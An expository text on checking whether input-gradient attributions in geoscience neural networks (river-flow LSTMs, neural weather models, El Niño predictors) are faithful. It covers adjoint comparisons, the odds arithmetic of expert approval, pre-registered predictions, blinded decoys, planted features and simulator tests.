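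Snow can lie for months before it reaches the river, so the model of the snowy basin should depend on older weather in spring than in summer. To test this, the team used integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, which after standardisation means average weather. They added the signed attributions of the five features for each day. They then found the earliest day on which this total changed by more than 0.002 from the day before, and counted the days from then to the prediction.

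In the snowy basin, this window was less than 10 to 20 days long in summer. It lengthened through the winter and reached 140 to 150 days in early April. In the basin without snow, it was 10 to 15 days in summer and reached about 120 days in the wet season, when water stored in the ground adds to the flow.

The seasonal change is good evidence that the models learned more than a fixed preference for recent weather. The exact window lengths are less certain, because the team chose the threshold by eye to exclude noise. A fixed threshold may also shorten the window in summer, when rainfall and river flow are low and the attributions may be smaller. Setting the threshold as a percentage of each prediction's largest daily change would reduce this problem.

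Kratzert and colleagues then examined the LSTM's ten memory cells. One closely followed an established hydrological model's estimates of snow on the ground. Precipitation increased this cell's value and sunlight reduced it, and the inputs mattered only at temperatures around or below freezing. This is a stricter check than a list of top features because it includes the sign of each feature's effect and the conditions under which the feature should matter. However, the team showed this for only one example, from the cell that best matched the snow estimates.

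The memory cells correlated less strongly with groundwater storage in the snowy basin than in the other one, even though groundwater supplies about 66% of the flow in the snowy basin and 44% in the other. The team says it can't explain this mismatch.

A less obvious mismatch is that the spring window doesn't cover the entire winter throughout the melt, although the team concludes that the model uses information from that whole period. The window stayed at 140 to 150 days from about 10 April to 9 June, so its start moved forward with the calendar. A 145-day window reaches back to mid-November on 10 April but only to mid-January on 9 June, and snow starts to accumulate in late October. If November's snowfall still mattered in June, the window should have grown by a day every day. The discrepancy is easy to miss because the team's explanation sounds right to anyone who knows how snowmelt works.

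### Comparing gradients with a physical model

Weather and ocean scientists can sometimes check rankings against a more precise reference than general knowledge. For some physical models, they have built an adjoint, a program that works backwards through a linearised version of the model's equations. It computes how a chosen result, such as the wind energy over one region, would respond to a tiny change in each value of the starting state. Backpropagation computes the same kind of gradient for a neural network, and Higgs (2026), who also worked on the marine model, describes the two methods as closely related. With an adjoint, analysts can compare the network's gradients with the physical model's, without turning general knowledge into an expected ranking.

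Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared a neural weather model's input gradients with a physical model's sensitivities for Xynthia, a deadly storm that hit western Europe in 2010. They differentiated the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay in the neural model's 36-hour forecast with respect to the starting state. The physical model's sensitivities came from its adjoint and had been published in an earlier study.

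The two sets of maps had very similar structures. Both showed that the storm's winds depended on a narrow band of moist air stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. Both also had an S-shaped pattern in the sensitivity to north-south wind. The neural model's maps were smoother, with lower peaks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a 2026 paper on sensitivity and attribution methods, presents the match as evidence that the model learned somewhat realistic dynamics and not just statistical associations.

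The team calls its comparison "purely qualitative". The two models started from different data, had different grids and variables, and calculated wind energy slightly differently. The storm was also in the neural model's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples. The neural model was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, but the team knows no physical reason for this sensitivity and treats it as a possible spurious correlation.

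They also changed the starting state in the direction of the gradient, and then in the opposite direction. After 36 hours, the first change had strengthened the winds and the second had weakened them by a similar amount. This indicates that the gradients described the neural model's response to changes of realistic size. It doesn't show that the atmosphere would respond the same way, though the physical model had behaved similarly in the earlier study.

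In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed most of the differences that complicate the Xynthia comparison. They simulated a fluid heated from below, trained four networks on the same 50 simulations, and compared the networks' gradients with the simulator's adjoint. The target quantity was the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead.

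All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. Their gradients differed much more. In the next table, a relative error of 0 is a perfect match, and a map of zeros would have an error of 1. For cosine similarity, higher is better.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of gradients | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
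| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

The gradients of three networks had larger relative errors than a map of zeros would have. The Swin Transformer's forecasts over the same 20 steps were almost as accurate as the best network's, but its gradients were no better than those of the least accurate network. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model's gradients describe the real system.

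To find where the errors came from, Chen and colleagues also changed the starting state by a finite amount. Each network responded much as its own gradient predicted, so the gradients described the networks accurately, but the networks had learned the wrong dependence on the starting state. An expert who rejected the Swin Transformer's map as unphysical would therefore have found a fault in the network, not in the attribution method.

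The same team then examined a model that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They had no adjoint for comparison, so they relied on indirect evidence. The average gradient maps for 11 El Niño events kept their main features when the team left out any of the three strongest events. The model's response to larger changes matched its gradients. The maps also agreed with known precursors, such as warming in the eastern Pacific and westerly winds that reinforce it. They describe this agreement as consistency with established dynamics, not direct validation.

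The maps also contain many patterns to explain. The team kept the grid points where the average gradient differed from zero at the 5% level, but on a grid of about 21,600 points, up to about 1,000 could pass this test by chance on each monthly map. Because neighbouring points vary together, these chance results would tend to form patches that look like real structures. Scientists know of possible links between El Niño and the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, which makes it easier to find an explanation for a patch in either ocean.

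### How much an expert's approval is worth

Suppose experts accept 80% of correct rankings and 50% of wrong ones. Their approval then multiplies the odds that a ranking is correct by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the ranking is correct rises from 50% to 62%. Disapproval is more informative, since it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and lowers the probability from 50% to 29%.

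An acceptance rate of 50% for wrong rankings is plausible. The marine model has eight physical inputs. If an oceanographer could give a good reason for each of six inputs to matter, they would accept a random top two in 15 of 28 cases, or 54%.

Analysts can also weaken the test without noticing, by trying several target quantities, baselines or ways of summing over time and showing only the version that makes the most sense. If each wrong ranking has an independent 50% chance of being accepted, at least one of four will be accepted 94% of the time. At least one of four correct rankings will be accepted almost always, so approval multiplies the odds that the rankings are correct by only 1.06.

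Experts in the same field have read the same textbooks, so asking several of them adds less evidence than asking independent judges would. Approval from three independent experts would multiply the odds by 1.6³, or about 4.1, but if the three would all accept or reject the same lists, their approvals provide no more evidence than one.

These calculations do not define "correct". A ranking is faithful if it accurately describes the model, but experts compare it with the real system. Suppose they accept 80% of faithful rankings when the model is sound but only 20% when it is flawed, because a faithful ranking of a flawed model should look wrong. Suppose they also accept half of all unfaithful rankings. If half the models are sound, experts accept 50% of both faithful and unfaithful rankings. Their approval is then no evidence that a ranking is faithful, although it does make it more likely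 that the model is sound.

Proxies cause the opposite error by letting a flawed or limited model produce a ranking that looks right. One of the dominant predictors in Nobin's pollution model was a satellite measure of how green the land is. Vegetation may affect pollution through dust and smoke. But it also changes with the seasons, so the model could be using it partly as a proxy for the time of year, and the ranking would be the same in either case.

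In the electric car studied in *A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors*, the signals selected for estimating temperatures were mainly other temperatures and coolant flow, which fitted expert knowledge. Selecting signals by correlation would probably also have linked temperatures with each other, but it gave much larger errors. Agreement with expert knowledge may therefore have been too loose a test to tell a good selection from a mediocre one.

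Visual realism is also an unreliable guide. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes simulated storms whose wind fields looked convincing, but researchers' calculations showed that they broke a basic physical relationship that governs mature cyclones, particularly near the centre. The example concerns forecasts rather than gradients, but it shows that visual inspection can miss a fault that calculation reveals.

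### Predictions written down first

The simplest improvement is for experts to write down their predictions before they see the ranking. If the oceanographer names two of the eight physical inputs in advance, a random ranking has a 1 in 28 chance (3.6%) of putting those two at the top. Suppose a correct ranking matches the prediction 30% of the time, because experts are often mistaken about details. A match then multiplies the odds that the ranking is correct rather than random by about 8, even though most correct rankings don't match.

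Besides naming the features, a useful prediction can specify the sign of an effect, the range of lags, and the conditions under which a feature should stop mattering. For the snowy river basin, a hydrologist could have predicted that the window of influence would lengthen by one day each day until the snow had gone. The window did not lengthen this way, and anyone who had written down the prediction would have noticed the mismatch.

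*Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) illustrates the difference between an explanation and a prediction. For Hurricane Ian, the model's forecast error was highly sensitive to sea surface temperature, which the paper calls expected because warm water helps cyclones form and intensify. That explanation would also have fitted many other results. The paper also concludes from the gradients that the forecast should improve if the westerly jet stream starts slightly further south. Rerunning the forecast with that change could show that this is false.

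### Blinded decoys

Experts can also judge rankings without knowing which one came from the gradients. The analyst mixes the gradient ranking with four decoys and asks the expert to pick the one that best describes the system. An expert who guesses will pick the gradient ranking 20% of the time. If experts pick it 60% of the time when it is correct, then a pick triples the odds that it is correct. Three independent picks with different sets of decoys would multiply those odds by 27. Both figures assume that experts find a wrong ranking no more attractive than the decoys.

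Decoy rankings made by shuffling feature names are easy for experts to reject. Better decoys come from a network with randomised weights, a network trained on shuffled labels, or a ranking of features by their correlation with the target. If experts can't tell the real ranking from the correlation ranking, their approval shows only that the real one contains features known to be associated with the outcome. For time lags, a decoy can keep the top features but use the seasonal pattern of another basin or engine.

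Neither the experts nor the person presenting the lists should know which list is the real ranking, and all lists should have the same format, because small hints can give the answer away. Blinding also prevents experts from adjusting their explanation to fit a result they already believe, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

### Planted features

An analyst can also add features that are known to be irrelevant, retrain the model and see where they rank. Suppose the engine model has 17 real sensors and the analyst adds ten irrelevant ones. A random ranking would keep all ten out of the top five 7.7% of the time. The added features should vary as smoothly over time as the real sensors do, since a ranking method may favour slowly changing features for reasons unrelated to the fault.

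The synthetic test in the virtual-sensor study was similar. The model had to copy two of the 1,000 signals, and it gave both at least 4.22 times as much relevance as any other signal. However, the signals were uncorrelated, which made the irrelevant ones easier to reject, and the test used learned relevance weights instead of input gradients.

Records from another year make harder decoys because they contain the right season but the wrong events. They could test whether the marine model uses sea temperature only as an indicator of the time of year. If so, the model should predict equally well when it is trained with the previous year's temperatures in place of the current ones.

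A network can overfit and depend on noise, so a high score for a planted noise feature doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is unfaithful. Replacing the feature with new noise and rerunning the model will show whether the network depends on it.

### Simulators with known equations

When the data come from a simulator, the analyst can compute the correct answer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests its methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection that behaves chaotically. With the usual constants, its three variables change at these rates:

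dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

These equations give exact values to check the gradients against. The rate of change of x does not depend on z, so z should have a slope of zero. For the rate of change of y, the slope for x is 28 − z. This slope is 8 when z is 20 and −12 when z is 40, so the effect of x reverses as the system moves. A ranking by absolute gradients would correctly give x a high score but would hide the reversal.

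The reference must cover the same time span as the forecast. Over a longer period, z affects x by changing y, which changes x. An adjoint, or rerunning the simulator with slightly different starting values, gives the correct slopes for any forecast length at which small changes still have a roughly proportional effect.

The marine model would suit this test because its one-dimensional simulator takes little compute to run. An analyst could raise the nitrate level slightly on one day, run the simulator forwards, and compare the change in diatoms with the change that the LSTM's gradient predicts. If they disagree, the analyst could make the same change in the LSTM's input. If the LSTM responds as its gradient predicts, the network has learned the wrong relationship; otherwise, the gradient describes the network poorly for a change of that size.
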